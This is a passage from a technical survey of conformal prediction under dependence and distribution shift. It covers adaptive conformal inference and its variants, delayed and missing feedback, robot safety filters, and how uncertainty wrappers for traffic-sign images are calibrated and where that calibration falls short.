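On coverage, there is a good case that these methods are not worth the trouble. Stocker and colleagues compared plain split conformal prediction, fixed weights, EnbPI and feedback updates of α on three simulated stationary series. All four came close to 90% coverage. EnbPI gave the widest intervals, and the plain method's were about as narrow as those from fixed weights and feedback updates. In the table above, the plain method falls short of its target coverage by one to four points.

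On real data, though, its intervals are more than three times as wide as those of the kernel method for wind, and nearly three times as wide for solar radiation. Some of this difference probably arises because plain split conformal prediction with absolute errors uses the same width at midnight as at noon, even though solar radiation is zero at night and easy to predict. Dividing each error by the typical error for that hour might remove much of the difference.

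Predictable errors also mean that the forecaster has left out usable information. If each error is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, adding 0.9 times the last error to the next forecast cuts the typical error by 56%. Plain split conformal prediction on the corrected forecast then also gives the narrower interval. A team can do the same with a more elaborate error model by training it on the early part of the series, freezing it, and calibrating its predicted quantiles on the later part. The finite-sample bounds for predictors with memory then apply, whereas SPCI and the kernel method offer no comparable guarantee for dependent data.

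Distribution shift is the stronger reason to go beyond the plain method. When Stocker and colleagues shifted the mean of a series at the start of the test period, the plain method's coverage fell to about 84%, while EnbPI, which kept adding new errors, stayed near 90%. They report that exponential weights did equally well. This is hard to explain because every calibration error dated from before the shift, and reweighting old errors cannot reveal new ones.

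Error models can react too slowly to abrupt changes. On simulated series with such changes, Xu and Xie found 87% coverage for SPCI, while Barber and colleagues report 91% for fixed weights combined with a model that also favours recent data. Xu and Xie had to lower α to 0.075 for SPCI to reach 90%, and its intervals were then slightly wider than those of the weighted method. A user who doesn't know the size of a shift beforehand can't choose that α in advance.

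| Method | What replaces exchangeability | Guarantee that remains | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Swapping the test score with a heavily weighted one barely changes the joint distribution | Finite-sample marginal coverage, minus the weighted swap distance | Strong short-range dependence, which makes the bound useless; inputs of a new kind |
| Block permutation | Exchangeable blocks, or strong mixing for the split version | Exact with exchangeable blocks and retraining; asymptotic for the split version | Drift; fewer than 1/α blocks |
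| EnbPI | Stationary noise with fading dependence, and a model that converges to the truth | Asymptotic coverage | Errors whose size depends on the recent past; late answers |
| SPCI | Stationary errors with fading dependence and a smooth conditional distribution | Asymptotic coverage given the recent past | Abrupt shifts; late answers |
| Kernel weights | Stationary, strongly mixing errors with a smooth conditional distribution | Asymptotic coverage given the recent past | Too few similar stretches in the past; late answers |
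| Flow-based sets | Networks that reproduce the distribution of errors given the past | Claimed exact marginal coverage, but only as good as the fit | A poor fit; late answers |
| Rolling recalibration | Slow drift and strong mixing | Approximate coverage, with an error that shrinks like T^(−1/3) | Abrupt shifts; persistent errors at long horizons |
| Leave-a-window-out | Stable training and a nearly cyclically exchangeable series | Finite-sample marginal coverage, minus terms for instability and dependence | Dependence that outlasts the window; unstable training; drift |

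## Adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive

The methods so far keep the error level α fixed and are designed to make past errors representative of the next one. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which adjusts the level instead. ACI enlarges the next prediction set after a miss and shrinks it slightly after a hit.

1. Start with a working level α₁, usually equal to the target α.
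2. At step t, use the 1−α_t quantile of the past scores as the threshold. If α_t is below 0, return every possible answer. If it is above 1, return the empty set.
3. When the true answer arrives, let err_t be 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and set α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

The step size γ determines how fast the level moves. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

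### Why the average error comes out right

The proof has two steps. The first is to show that α_t always stays between −γ and 1+γ. When α_t is below 0, the prediction set contains every possible outcome, so the next outcome is a hit and α_t rises. When α_t is above 1, the set is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and α_t falls. Each update moves α_t by less than γ, so it can't go below 0 or above 1 by more than that.

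Second, add up the updates from step 1 to step T. The intermediate levels cancel, which leaves

α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses).

Dividing by γT shows that the average error minus α equals (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT). Because α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1+γ, the absolute value of this difference is at most (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With α = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the bound is about 18 percentage points for γ = 0.005 and 2 points for γ = 0.05. An error as large as 18 points is possible only when coverage is too high. Misses exceed the target of 100 only if α_{T+1} is below α₁ = 0.1, and α_{T+1} cannot fall below −γ. So there are at most 121 misses in 1,000 steps for γ = 0.005, and at most 103 for γ = 0.05.

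The same sum works for any window. If the level falls from 0.15 to 0.05 over 500 steps with γ = 0.005, coverage in that window is exactly 86%, four points below the 90% target.

This argument uses only the update rule and the two extreme sets. It makes no probabilistic assumptions, so it holds for dependent data, drifting data and inputs that the model's own outputs have changed. It holds even if an opponent who knows the algorithm chooses each answer after seeing the prediction set.

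### The price of a large step

A large γ tightens the bound but makes the sets unstable. If the data are independent and the score distribution is known exactly, the chance of a miss at step t is α_t itself, and α_t varies around 0.1 with a standard deviation of √(0.045γ). That is 1.5 percentage points for γ = 0.005 and 4.7 for γ = 0.05, even though the correct level stays at 0.1. At γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take α_t from 0.1 to −0.035, and the method then returns every possible answer for seven steps.

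Strong dependence makes this worse. In the earlier video example, the distance error is constant within a scene. If the system receives the true distance after every frame, and the error in a long scene equals the median of past errors, the interval contains the true distance in every frame at first. With γ = 0.05, the level rises by 0.005 per frame. After 80 frames it reaches 0.5 and the interval has become too short. The method then misses one frame in ten until the scene ends. The next scene starts with a level of about 0.5, so the interval covers its first frame only about half the time, compared with 90% for a fixed threshold.

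With γ = 0.005, the same climb would take 800 frames. The step γ therefore has to be small enough that the level hardly moves within one scene, but large enough that γT is well above 1. It can meet both conditions only if the recording is much longer than a scene.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* used γ = 0.005 on daily stock volatility, with thresholds computed from the previous 1,250 trading days. The paper shows results for four of the 12 stocks it examined, chosen because a fixed α clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, the fixed level failed during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage over 500-day windows stayed within the range expected if misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 10%. ACI also did well on the other eight stocks.

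### What the promise allows

We can't infer much about any particular prediction from a guarantee that holds for all data. For example, the cycle of nine full sets and one empty set described earlier satisfies it perfectly. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a "trivial predictor" among its baselines to check how informative the coverage figures are.

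An adversary can also choose when the misses occur. If γ = 0.005 and the adversary supplies easy answers for 1,800 steps, every step is a hit and the level climbs from 0.1 to 1. The adversary can then force 223 misses in a row before the method returns a full set. The overall miss rate is 11%, close to the target, but all the misses fall in one stretch. A long calm period followed by a crisis can produce a similar pattern without an adversary.

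Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, discuss a criticism by Bastani and colleagues that adaptive conformal inference (ACI) may reach its coverage without ever learning the right level, by swinging between too high and too low so that the errors cancel. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) attributes the popularity of long-run coverage largely to the wish to avoid any assumption about the distribution. Someone willing to assume that the distribution drifts slowly can aim for a stronger guarantee than long-run coverage.

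### Running several step sizes at once

The best γ depends on how fast the data change, which users don't know in advance and which may itself change. Gibbs and Candès's answer is dynamically-tuned ACI, or DtACI:

1. Run several copies of ACI side by side, each with its own step size and its own level.
2. At each step, pick one copy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and use its level.
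3. When the true answer arrives, find β_t, the largest level at which the set would still have contained it. Reduce each copy's weight according to how far its level was from β_t.
4. Give every copy a small extra share of the total weight, so that one that did badly in the past can recover quickly.
5. Update each copy's level according to whether its own set would have missed.

The distance in step 3 is the pinball loss, which weights each unit of distance by α when the level is too low and the set is larger than necessary, and by 1−α when the level is too high and the set misses the outcome. At α = 0.1, each unit of distance on the side of a miss counts nine times as much. ACI's update is a gradient step on this loss.

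The extra share in step 4 is the main difference from AgACI, an earlier method by Zaffran and colleagues that gives all past losses similar importance. AgACI can be slow to move to a larger step size when an abrupt shift follows a long calm period. However, DtACI needs the answer itself to compute β_t, whereas ACI needs only an indication of whether the set missed it.

### Guarantees on every interval

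In *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) aimed for good performance within every stretch of time. Their example is a series whose scores are all 1 in the first half and 100 in the second. On such a series, a method can look acceptable overall and still be badly off in one half.

The SAOCP algorithm adjusts the threshold with a guarantee on regret, which is a method's total pinball loss minus that of the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight. Alternating between full and empty prediction sets gives excellent coverage, but on some simple data its regret grows in proportion to time, so a regret bound that grows more slowly rules it out. SAOCP starts a new threshold tracker at every step and weights the active trackers by their recent performance. Each tracker's lifetime is proportional to the largest power of two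 that divides its starting time, so most are short-lived and a few last long. On every interval of length k, SAOCP's regret is at most of order √k, apart from logarithmic factors.

Per step, this bound is of order 1/√k, so it is weak for an interval of ten steps. It also applies to the loss rather than the coverage, and neither kind of bound implies the other without further assumptions. A coverage guarantee on every short interval would be useless against an adversary. To allow at most one miss in any ten consecutive steps, for example, a method would have to return every possible answer for nine steps after each miss.

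### Control, decaying steps and groups

ACI adjusts its threshold using only the latest outcome. Engineers often use PID controllers, which also respond to the accumulated error and to where the error is heading. Gui and colleagues describe a conformal version from 2023 by Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani. It combines a threshold that moves after each hit or miss, a correction for the accumulated coverage error, and a forecast of future score quantiles. With the forecast, the interval can widen before a period that is predictably hard to forecast, such as the evening peak in electricity demand, instead of after the first misses.

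Another remedy for unstable sets is to update the threshold q_t directly, with steps η_t that shrink over time: q_{t+1} = q_t + η_t(err_t − α). In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024), Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the scores lie between 0 and B and the steps never grow, average coverage over the first T predictions is within (B+η₁)/(η_T·T) of the target for any data. They also show that on independent data from one distribution, if the steps shrink slightly faster than 1/√t and the score function converges, the chance of covering the next answer approaches 1−α, which ends the swings in coverage described earlier.

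The bound is then looser, and the threshold adapts to change more slowly. For scores between 0 and 1 and η_t = t^(−0.6), the bound is 12.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps and two percentage points after 100,000. At step 100,000, each miss raises the threshold by only 0.0009, so if a shift then requires a rise of 0.2, it takes more than 200 misses.

If ACI keeps a separate level for each group of inputs, such as day, night and rain, its long-run guarantee holds for each group, because the proof applies to each group's sequence on its own. With γ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the number of misses in a group can exceed 10% of its inputs by at most three, so 100 rainy inputs produce at most 13 misses.

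Separate levels work only if each input belongs to one group. Multivalid methods, by Bastani and colleagues, control coverage for each group and each range of the threshold, under smoothness conditions on the scores. Controlling coverage for each range rules out alternating between full and empty sets, because coverage when the threshold was very high would be 100% instead of 90%.

### What it costs to enforce long-run coverage

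All these methods protect against harmful data that may never arrive. In November 2026, Gui and colleagues worked out how much worse the methods perform because of this protection when the data turn out to be harmless.

On every possible data sequence, and after any number of steps T, a method's miss rate must be within κT^(−β) of α. A larger β makes this constraint stricter. The researchers then run the method on independent draws from one distribution, with scores that follow a continuous distribution. They compare it with an oracle, an ideal method whose chance of covering the next answer is always exactly 1−α. The method's penalty is the expected number of steps on which only one of the two covers the answer.

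The lowest achievable cost grows like T^max(1/2, β). When β is at most 1/2, this is √T, and every method, including split conformal prediction, incurs it because the right threshold must be learned from data. When β is above 1/2, the cost grows like T^β because the constraint then allows less than the √T fluctuation in the oracle's own misses, described earlier.

A simple method achieves the lowest rate. It runs split conformal prediction and counts the misses. If another miss would break the constraint, it returns the set of all possible answers, and if another hit would break it, it returns the empty set. ACI with steps proportional to t^(−(1−β)) satisfies the same kind of constraint, but its rate is T^((1+β)/2), which is higher for every β between 0 and 1. For T = 250,000, the length of the simulations, the formulas give the following orders of magnitude, with constants left out.

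| β | Allowed deviation in the number of misses | Lowest possible disagreement with the oracle | Disagreement of ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6,000 | 500 | 3,200 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 11,000 |
| 0.7 | 42 | 6,000 | 39,000 |

The simulations, with 500 repetitions, followed these growth rates, even though ACI started from the correct threshold.

The truncated method is still not necessarily the better choice for a drifting series, because its underlying threshold adapts no faster than split conformal prediction when the data shift, and it compensates with full and empty sets. Gui and colleagues leave open how to combine such a constraint with informative sets under drift. Dependence can also make the number of misses vary more. If misses come in runs of about 20, as in the earlier camera example, the number of misses in 10,000 frames has a standard deviation of about 180 under a fixed threshold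 with exactly 90% marginal coverage, compared with 30 for independent misses. A limit that rarely matters for independent data would then force full and empty sets much more often.

### Late, missing and selective answers

The main limit on every method in this section is that it requires the outcomes of its predictions. For example, if a car never receives the true distances, α_t never changes.

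Outcomes often arrive late, as with forecasts several steps ahead. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study the rule α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ(α − err_t), where τ is the delay. With τ = 10, the level at step 11 depends only on step 1, and the level at step 12 only on step 2. The method is therefore equivalent to ten separate copies of ACI, each updated every tenth step, and the bound on the coverage error is τ times as large as it would be without the delay. For γ = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, the bound rises from two percentage points to 19.

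A single level updated as each answer arrives learns faster than interleaved copies, but it overshoots because several predictions go out before the effect of an update is visible, as *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) points out. Suppose that α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, and that after a sudden shift only the full set covers the truth for a while. Without extra delay, ACI misses three times and then returns seven full sets before trying a smaller one. If each answer arrives in time only for the tenth prediction after its own, a single level misses 12 times. Once all these misses are reported, the level has fallen to −0.44, and 97 full sets follow. The ten interleaved copies miss 30 times in total and return 70 full sets.

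*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that a single level keeps a long-run guarantee when answers arrive up to D rounds late, but the step-size terms in the bound are multiplied by D. The paper on sequential loss minimization reduces jumps in the level by averaging answers that belong together. In its consumer complaint data, the answers for one day's complaints arrive on different days and together move the level by one full step.

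The usefulness of a late outcome depends on how long errors persist. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the memory length L, the time in which the correlation between errors falls to 37%. If each error is 0.95 times the previous one plus noise, L is about 20 steps. In that case, 77% of the correlation remains after a delay of five steps and 13% after a delay of 40. In their simulations, this ratio largely explained interval quality for errors of this kind. It explained less when only the size of the errors persisted or when the series switched between regimes.

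Some outcomes never arrive. If ACI updates only when an outcome arrives, its guarantee covers only those steps, and it could miss on all the rest. This is harmless if the outcomes are missing at random, but often they aren't. For example, patients who feel well may skip the follow-up visit. A system may also lose outcomes because it lacks the capacity to track every open prediction. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) treats the choice of which predictions to track, and for how long, as part of the method.

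Sometimes the feedback depends on the prediction set. For example, a support worker who gets a short list of suggested categories clicks the right one if it is there and otherwise moves on. The true category is revealed only if the set contains it; otherwise, the only feedback is that the set missed. This is enough for plain ACI, but not for methods whose updates depend on the size of the miss. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) develops a method for this case that also aims to keep the sets small.

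The hardest case is a system that learns the true answer only when it makes no prediction. For example, an automated monitor might check most messages to a chatbot on its own and pass a few to a human, whose verdict is the only ground truth. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) handles this case with random queries. In each of T rounds, the method queries the true answer with probability T^(−1/3) and otherwise returns a prediction set. Each query shows how every candidate threshold would have done in that round, and the method favours thresholds that would have covered the answer with small sets. Expected coverage falls short of the user's chosen level by at most order T^(−1/3), even though each query counts as a miss.

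That means querying 10% of rounds over 1,000 rounds, and 1% over a million. The queries have to be random, because a monitor that escalates only the messages that are difficult for it would learn its threshold from those alone. The proof also assumes that the data sequence is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover users who change their messages in response to the monitor. ACI doesn't need this assumption, but it does need the answer for every round.

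### A robot that checks its own forecasts

A robot can use its next observation in place of the true answer to score a prediction. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) apply ACI to a robot with two policies, one that pursues the task and a backup trained for safety. A learned function estimates how safe the task policy's next action is. One step later, the robot recomputes this value from its new observation, and the score is how much the first estimate overstated safety. ACI uses these scores to set a margin, and the robot switches to the backup when the estimate minus the margin is too low.

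In simulation, the method led to fewer safety violations than a fixed switching threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. The researchers call the guarantee soft because the computed lower bound on the next safety value holds, in the long run, in a fraction 1−α of steps. A robot can still collide in the remaining steps, and there is no guarantee that the backup is safe.

The "true" safety value also comes from the learned function. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, object that if this function is based on a wrong model of the world, the two estimates can agree and both be wrong. They instead apply ACI to the difference between the state the robot predicted and the state it infers from the camera image. In a test where a slippery patch made a simulated car move 1.5 times as fast as in training, their filter intervened early, while the earlier method let the car collide.

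Cao and Bansal also cap the size of the uncertainty set, because very large sets contain states that make no physical sense. The cap rules out the full set, which ACI's proof relies on. They therefore choose the cap by calibrating on whole runs. Their guarantee holds only for new runs that are exchangeable with the calibration runs.

### A test on conversation logs

Unlike the distance to a car, the cost of a language model's response is known as soon as the response is complete. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) uses conformal prediction to set an upper bound on the number of tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) that an agent's next action will use, so that a gate can block actions that might exceed the budget. One test replays public ChatGPT conversations, calibrating the bound on 12,714 responses from short conversations and applying it to 29,314 responses from long ones, with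 a 90% target.

The fixed bound's coverage drifted to 98.8%, which made it too cautious. A gate using it would have blocked actions that were within the budget. ACI with γ = 0.02 brought coverage back to 90.0%.

Over the whole test, the second figure is weak evidence of how well the method had learned the costs. With 29,314 updates and γ = 0.02, the proof at the start of this section guarantees that correctly implemented updates produce coverage within 0.16 points of 90% on any data, so the trivial predictor would have scored the same. Counting the affordable actions that each bound blocks would better measure what the updates gained.

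## Uncertainty wrappers for successive images of the same object

The methods of the previous section need the true answers, but a car that passes a speed-limit sign gets no feedback on whether it read the sign correctly. An uncertainty wrapper can still use the car's many images of the same sign, because developers calibrate the wrapper before deployment. However, the images resemble one another, so a misreading in one frame often recurs in the next.

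### Building a wrapper

1. List the quality factors and decide how to measure each one at run time. For rain, Gerber and colleagues suggest a rain sensor or a neural network trained to detect rain in the image.
2. Run the model on labelled training inputs and record whether each answer was right. Train a decision tree to predict this from the quality factors.
3. Pass a separate calibration set through the tree. Remove splits until every leaf holds a minimum number of calibration inputs.
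4. Compute the Clopper–Pearson limit, or another binomial upper bound, for each leaf.
5. Estimate the probability that the current input lies outside the conditions the wrapper was built for, and add it to the leaf's bound.

The calibration inputs, unlike the training inputs, have to be representative of real use, because a leaf's error rate depends on the mix of conditions within it. For a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator, Gerber and colleagues varied the weather uniformly in training, which gave the tree many examples of rare weather. For calibration, they sampled the weather from ten years of real observations.

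In step 5, Kläs and Sembach make the worst-case assumption that the model is always wrong outside the intended conditions, because nobody can collect a representative sample of all such inputs. If u is the leaf's bound and p is the probability that an input is outside those conditions, the total uncertainty is u(1−p) + p.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) applies the same formula to a stop-sign detector that may miss at most 0.2% of signs without a warning. If 0.05% of inputs are out of scope, perhaps because the car has crossed into France or because Germany has redesigned its signs, the detector may miss only 0.15% of the signs within its scope. The value of p depends partly on expert judgement, so the total is no longer a purely statistical bound.

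*Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (Fraunhofer IESE, 2024) describes a newer scope check that uses the images themselves. It measures how far the distribution of a batch of 50 images is from that of the training data, then converts this distance into an expected error rate using a curve fitted on artificially degraded images. The estimated error rates were between 0 and 0.11 for ten batches of German traffic signs and between 0.88 and 1 for ten batches of house numbers.

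Dependence between successive images could make this check unreliable. The degraded images are a random selection, so a typical batch shows many different signs. But fifty consecutive frames from a car might show only two signs, and their distribution would be far from the training data even on an ordinary German street. The curve also has no confidence bound.

The wrapper's developers work at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute that helped write a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, public since January 2024. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, the specification uses wrappers as an example of how to meet its requirements. An international counterpart, which ISO/IEC registered in August 2024, is in development. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* describes a 30-month project that contributes to it.

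### Hard boundaries and a misleading score

A tree that splits at 15 metres can give very different bounds for a pedestrian at 14.9 metres and one at 15.1. Gerber and colleagues therefore tested five smoother alternatives, including random forests. They used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimated error probability and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer), so lower scores are better. The score's overconfidence component is the mean squared amount by which estimates fall below the observed error rate.

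Overconfidence was 0.0000007 for the plain tree and between 0.059 and 0.108 for the alternatives. Much of this gap is probably an artefact of the usual calculation, which compares each estimate with the error rate among inputs that received the same estimate. A smooth method gives almost every input its own estimate, so most groups contain a single input and have an observed error rate of 0 or 100%. Every error in such a group then counts as overconfidence. The published figures fit this explanation, since poor calibration accounts for nearly the entire Brier score of the two smoothest methods.

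The plain tree still has an advantage for anyone who needs a guarantee, because its leaves are fixed groups, so developers can count the errors in each one and compute a bound.

### Voting over successive images

The wrapper described so far is stateless, meaning it evaluates each image on its own. Groß and colleagues added a buffer that stores the model's answers and their estimated uncertainties for all images of the current object. The buffer empties when the tracking component reports a new object.

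The system returns the most frequent answer in the buffer, and the latest answer decides a tie. A second decision tree, built and calibrated like the first, bounds the probability that this vote is wrong. It uses the quality factors of the current image and four factors from the buffer:

- the agreement ratio, which is the share of answers that match the vote
- the length of the series so far
- the number of distinct answers
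- the cumulative certainty, which is the sum of 1−u over the images whose answer matches the vote

Suppose the model reads a speed limit as 50, 50, 80, 50 and 50, with uncertainties of 10%, 8%, 20%, 5% and 3%. The vote is 50, the agreement ratio is 0.8, the length is 5 and there are two distinct answers. The cumulative certainty is 0.90 + 0.92 + 0.95 + 0.97 = 3.74.

All this depends on the tracker detecting the change from one sign to the next. If it misses the change after eight readings of "50", the new sign needs eight readings of its own before the vote changes. Groß and colleagues took the start and end of each series from their dataset, so their results do not include tracking errors.

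### Product, minimum and maximum

A simpler approach is to leave out the second tree and combine the uncertainties of the single images with a formula. Groß and colleagues compare three such formulas:

- product: u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ
- minimum: the smallest of u₁, …, uₙ
- maximum: the largest of u₁, …, uₙ

If the model's errors are independent, the product of the images' error rates is the probability that it misreads every image. Even then, the product understates the error rate of a majority vote, which can be wrong when the model misreads only some of the images. With three images that each have a 10% error rate, the product is 0.1%, but the vote could be wrong 2.8% of the time because two matching misreadings are enough to outvote the correct answer.

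Dependence between errors widens the gap between the product of the error rates and the vote's actual error rate. If dirt on the lens causes all three errors together, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, which is 100 times the product of 0.1%. In the traffic-sign study, the model misread 7.89% of single images. Raising that rate to the tenth power gives about 10⁻¹¹, but the vote after ten images was wrong in 3.69% of cases.

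The minimum is the uncertainty of the clearest image. Groß and colleagues consider it valid if no single estimate is too low. In practice some estimates are too low, and taking the smallest of ten tends to select them. The minimum can also refer to a different answer from the one the vote produces. If the model reads the clearest image as 80 and the vote is 50, a low uncertainty for that image is evidence against the vote.

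Groß and colleagues call taking the maximum the worst-case approach. It is usually too cautious, but under some kinds of dependence the error rate of a vote can exceed the maximum. Suppose again that three images each have a 10% error rate, but that whenever errors occur, exactly two images give the same wrong answer. The vote is then wrong 15% of the time. Twice the average error rate of the images is an upper limit under any dependence, because a wrong vote requires at least half of the answers to be wrong.

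### The German traffic-sign study

The study used 1,307 series containing 39,209 images from a public German benchmark. Each series shows one physical sign in 29 or 30 images as a car approaches it. Groß and colleagues randomly assigned 522 series to training, 392 to calibration and 392 to testing, so all images of a sign stayed in the same set.

The benchmark has no information on weather or the state of the camera, so the researchers added nine kinds of artificial defect, such as rain, darkness, motion blur and dirt on the lens. They used historical weather data and German street locations to choose realistic combinations. They made 28 versions of each calibration and test series, with different conditions. From each version they took ten successive images, starting at a random point to avoid bias from the distance to the sign.

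Voting reduced the average error rate over the ten positions from 7.89% to 5.57%. It made no difference for the first two images, because the latest answer decides a tie. With voting, the error rate at the tenth image was 3.69%, partly because the sign is closer by then and looks larger, which makes single images easier to read too.

| Answer | Uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
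|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Stateless wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote | Stateless wrapper, current image | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote | Product | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote | Minimum | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote | Maximum | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote | Timeseries-aware wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

For comparison, an estimator that always reported the vote's average error rate of 5.57% would score 0.0526. The product is only slightly better, and the maximum is worse. Only the timeseries-aware wrapper is much better.

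The square root of the product's overconfidence is 0.075, so its estimates were too low by a root mean square of 7.5 percentage points. Multiplying ten estimates produces many distinct values, so the grouping problem described above may inflate this figure. But the researchers also sorted the cases by estimated certainty and compared the estimates with the actual error rate in steps of 10%. The product was too low in almost every step, so the grouping problem alone does not explain its overconfidence.

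The agreement ratio was the most useful of the four factors. It lowered the Brier score from 0.0498 to 0.0370 on its own, and adding the cumulative certainty was enough to reach 0.0356. The length of the series didn't help on its own.

In 65.9% of cases, the wrapper gave an upper bound of 0.72% on the error probability, with a stated confidence of 99.9%. The stateless wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to about half as many cases.

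### Whether the bounds treat images as independent

Groß and colleagues reject the product because errors within a series are strongly dependent. The same dependence affects the leaf bounds. They set the minimum leaf size at 200 samples and compute a statistical bound for each leaf, but describe no correction for images of the same sign, so they appear to count every image as an independent trial.

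We can estimate how much this matters for the 0.72% bound. The calibration set has 392 signs in 28 versions with ten images each, or 109,760 images. If about 65.9% of them fall into the leaf with the lowest bound, as in the test set, that leaf holds about 72,000 images. A binomial bound of 0.72% then implies about 450 errors, or an observed error rate of 0.62%. The same error rate gives very different bounds depending on what counts as one trial.

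| One independent trial | Trials in the leaf | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| An image | About 72,000 | 0.72% |
| A series in one set of conditions | About 7,200 | 0.97% |
| A physical sign | At most 392 | About 3% |

The lower two rows assume that the model gets either all the images in a trial right or all of them wrong. Real errors are less uniform, since a sign that is unreadable in fog may be clear in sunshine. The valid bound therefore lies between 0.72% and 3%. But without an assumption about how errors vary within a sign, 392 signs can't support a bound below 1.75%, even if the model makes no errors.

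The wrapper's overconfidence of 0.0 is encouraging because it means that its estimates were not below the observed error rates on 392 held-out signs. But this is one test with a limited number of signs. If errors depended entirely on the sign, a leaf with a true error rate of 1% would still have an observed error rate of at most 0.72% in about a quarter of such tests.

Splitting the data by object makes such a test fair, but it doesn't make the calibration images independent. Gerber and colleagues also kept each recorded sequence within a single dataset, then calibrated on 402,040 data points at 99.99% confidence. The number of separate sequences in each leaf would be a better indication of how strong those bounds are than the number of data points.

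The error is largest in small leaves. As in the earlier example, 200 error-free images give a bound of 3.4%, but if they are ten identical images of each of 20 signs, the valid bound is 29%. The stated confidence is also wrong. If the true error rate is just above 3.4%, 20 independent signs are all error-free about half the time, so the wrapper reports a bound that is too low in about 50% of calibration sets, rather than the permitted 0.1% at most.

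In a safety test for their stop-sign detector, Kläs and colleagues allow fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images to demonstrate a miss rate of at most 0.2% with 99.99% confidence. If the images were ten near-copies each of 10,000 signs, the detector could miss only five signs, or 50 images. With 30 near-copies each, as in the traffic-sign benchmark, there would be about 3,300 signs, and the detector would fail even with no misses because the target requires at least 4,601 independent signs.

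Developers can avoid the problem by calibrating on one random image per sign in each leaf, the counterpart of calibrating on whole recordings. They then have to set the minimum leaf size as a number of signs.

### When a correct average is not enough

In the blood-cell study, Jöckel and colleagues added up the bounds for single cells to get a range for the share of each cell type in a blood sample. For the lower limit, they counted each cell the model assigned to that type as 1−u of a cell, where u is the cell's uncertainty. For the upper limit, they counted these cells in full and added the uncertainties of the remaining cells. The ranges usually contained the true share in the 34 test samples, but some were too narrow.

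For one sample, the model misclassified many natural killer cells and the range didn't include the true value. Jöckel and colleagues suspect the calibration data are the cause, because cells from the same blood sample are not independent. They add that collecting independent cells would take an unrealistic number of blood samples.

Another possible cause would remain even with more donors. A leaf's bound limits the average error rate over all samples, but errors can concentrate in a few of them. Suppose the model misclassifies every natural killer cell from one donor in 100 and makes no errors for the others. A bound of 1% per cell is then correct, but the range for that one donor is badly wrong. A guarantee for each new blood sample requires calibration on the error in each whole sample's total.

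### Wrapper and conformal guarantees compared

Repeated images affect wrappers and conformal prediction differently. A conformal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, whereas a wrapper's confidence level describes how often a single calibration set gives a bound that is too low.

If the 200 images again show 20 signs, ten images each, suppose all images of a sign have the same nonconformity score but scores differ between signs. With a 90% target, split conformal prediction picks the 181st smallest score, which belongs to the 19th of the 20 signs ranked by score. Average coverage on new signs is 19/21, or 90.5%, so the guarantee still holds. The wrapper's confidence, by contrast, can fall from 99.9% to 50% on the same number of images.

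Conformal prediction is still unsafe to use on 20 signs, because its coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for 200 independent images. A user who asked for 90% coverage with a stated confidence would have the same problem as the user of a wrapper.

In exchange, the wrapper gives a separate bound for each set of conditions. In Jöckel and colleagues' benchmark comparison, adding a wrapper to conformal prediction also gave the best conditional coverage.

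Even when the images are independent, a tree with more leaves can be more likely to have at least one bound that is too low, because the confidence level applies to each leaf separately. A tree of depth 8, as in the traffic-sign study, can have up to 256 leaves. At 99.9% confidence per leaf, the probability that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 26%. To have 99.9% confidence that all 256 bounds hold together, a developer can compute each at 99.9996%. A leaf with 200 independent images and no errors then has a bound of 6.0% instead of 3.4%.

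## Covering every step of a run at once

A developer who wants all 256 leaf bounds of a wrapper to hold at once has to compute each one more strictly, and the steps of a run pose the same problem. If an agent's prediction sets contain the truth 90% of the time at each of ten steps, coverage of the whole run can range from 0%, when every run has exactly one miss, to 90%, when the same 10% of runs miss at every step. The intervals described by Lin and colleagues are the best case by this measure, because they always miss the same 10% of patients and cover everyone else at every visit.

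### Why step guarantees do not add up

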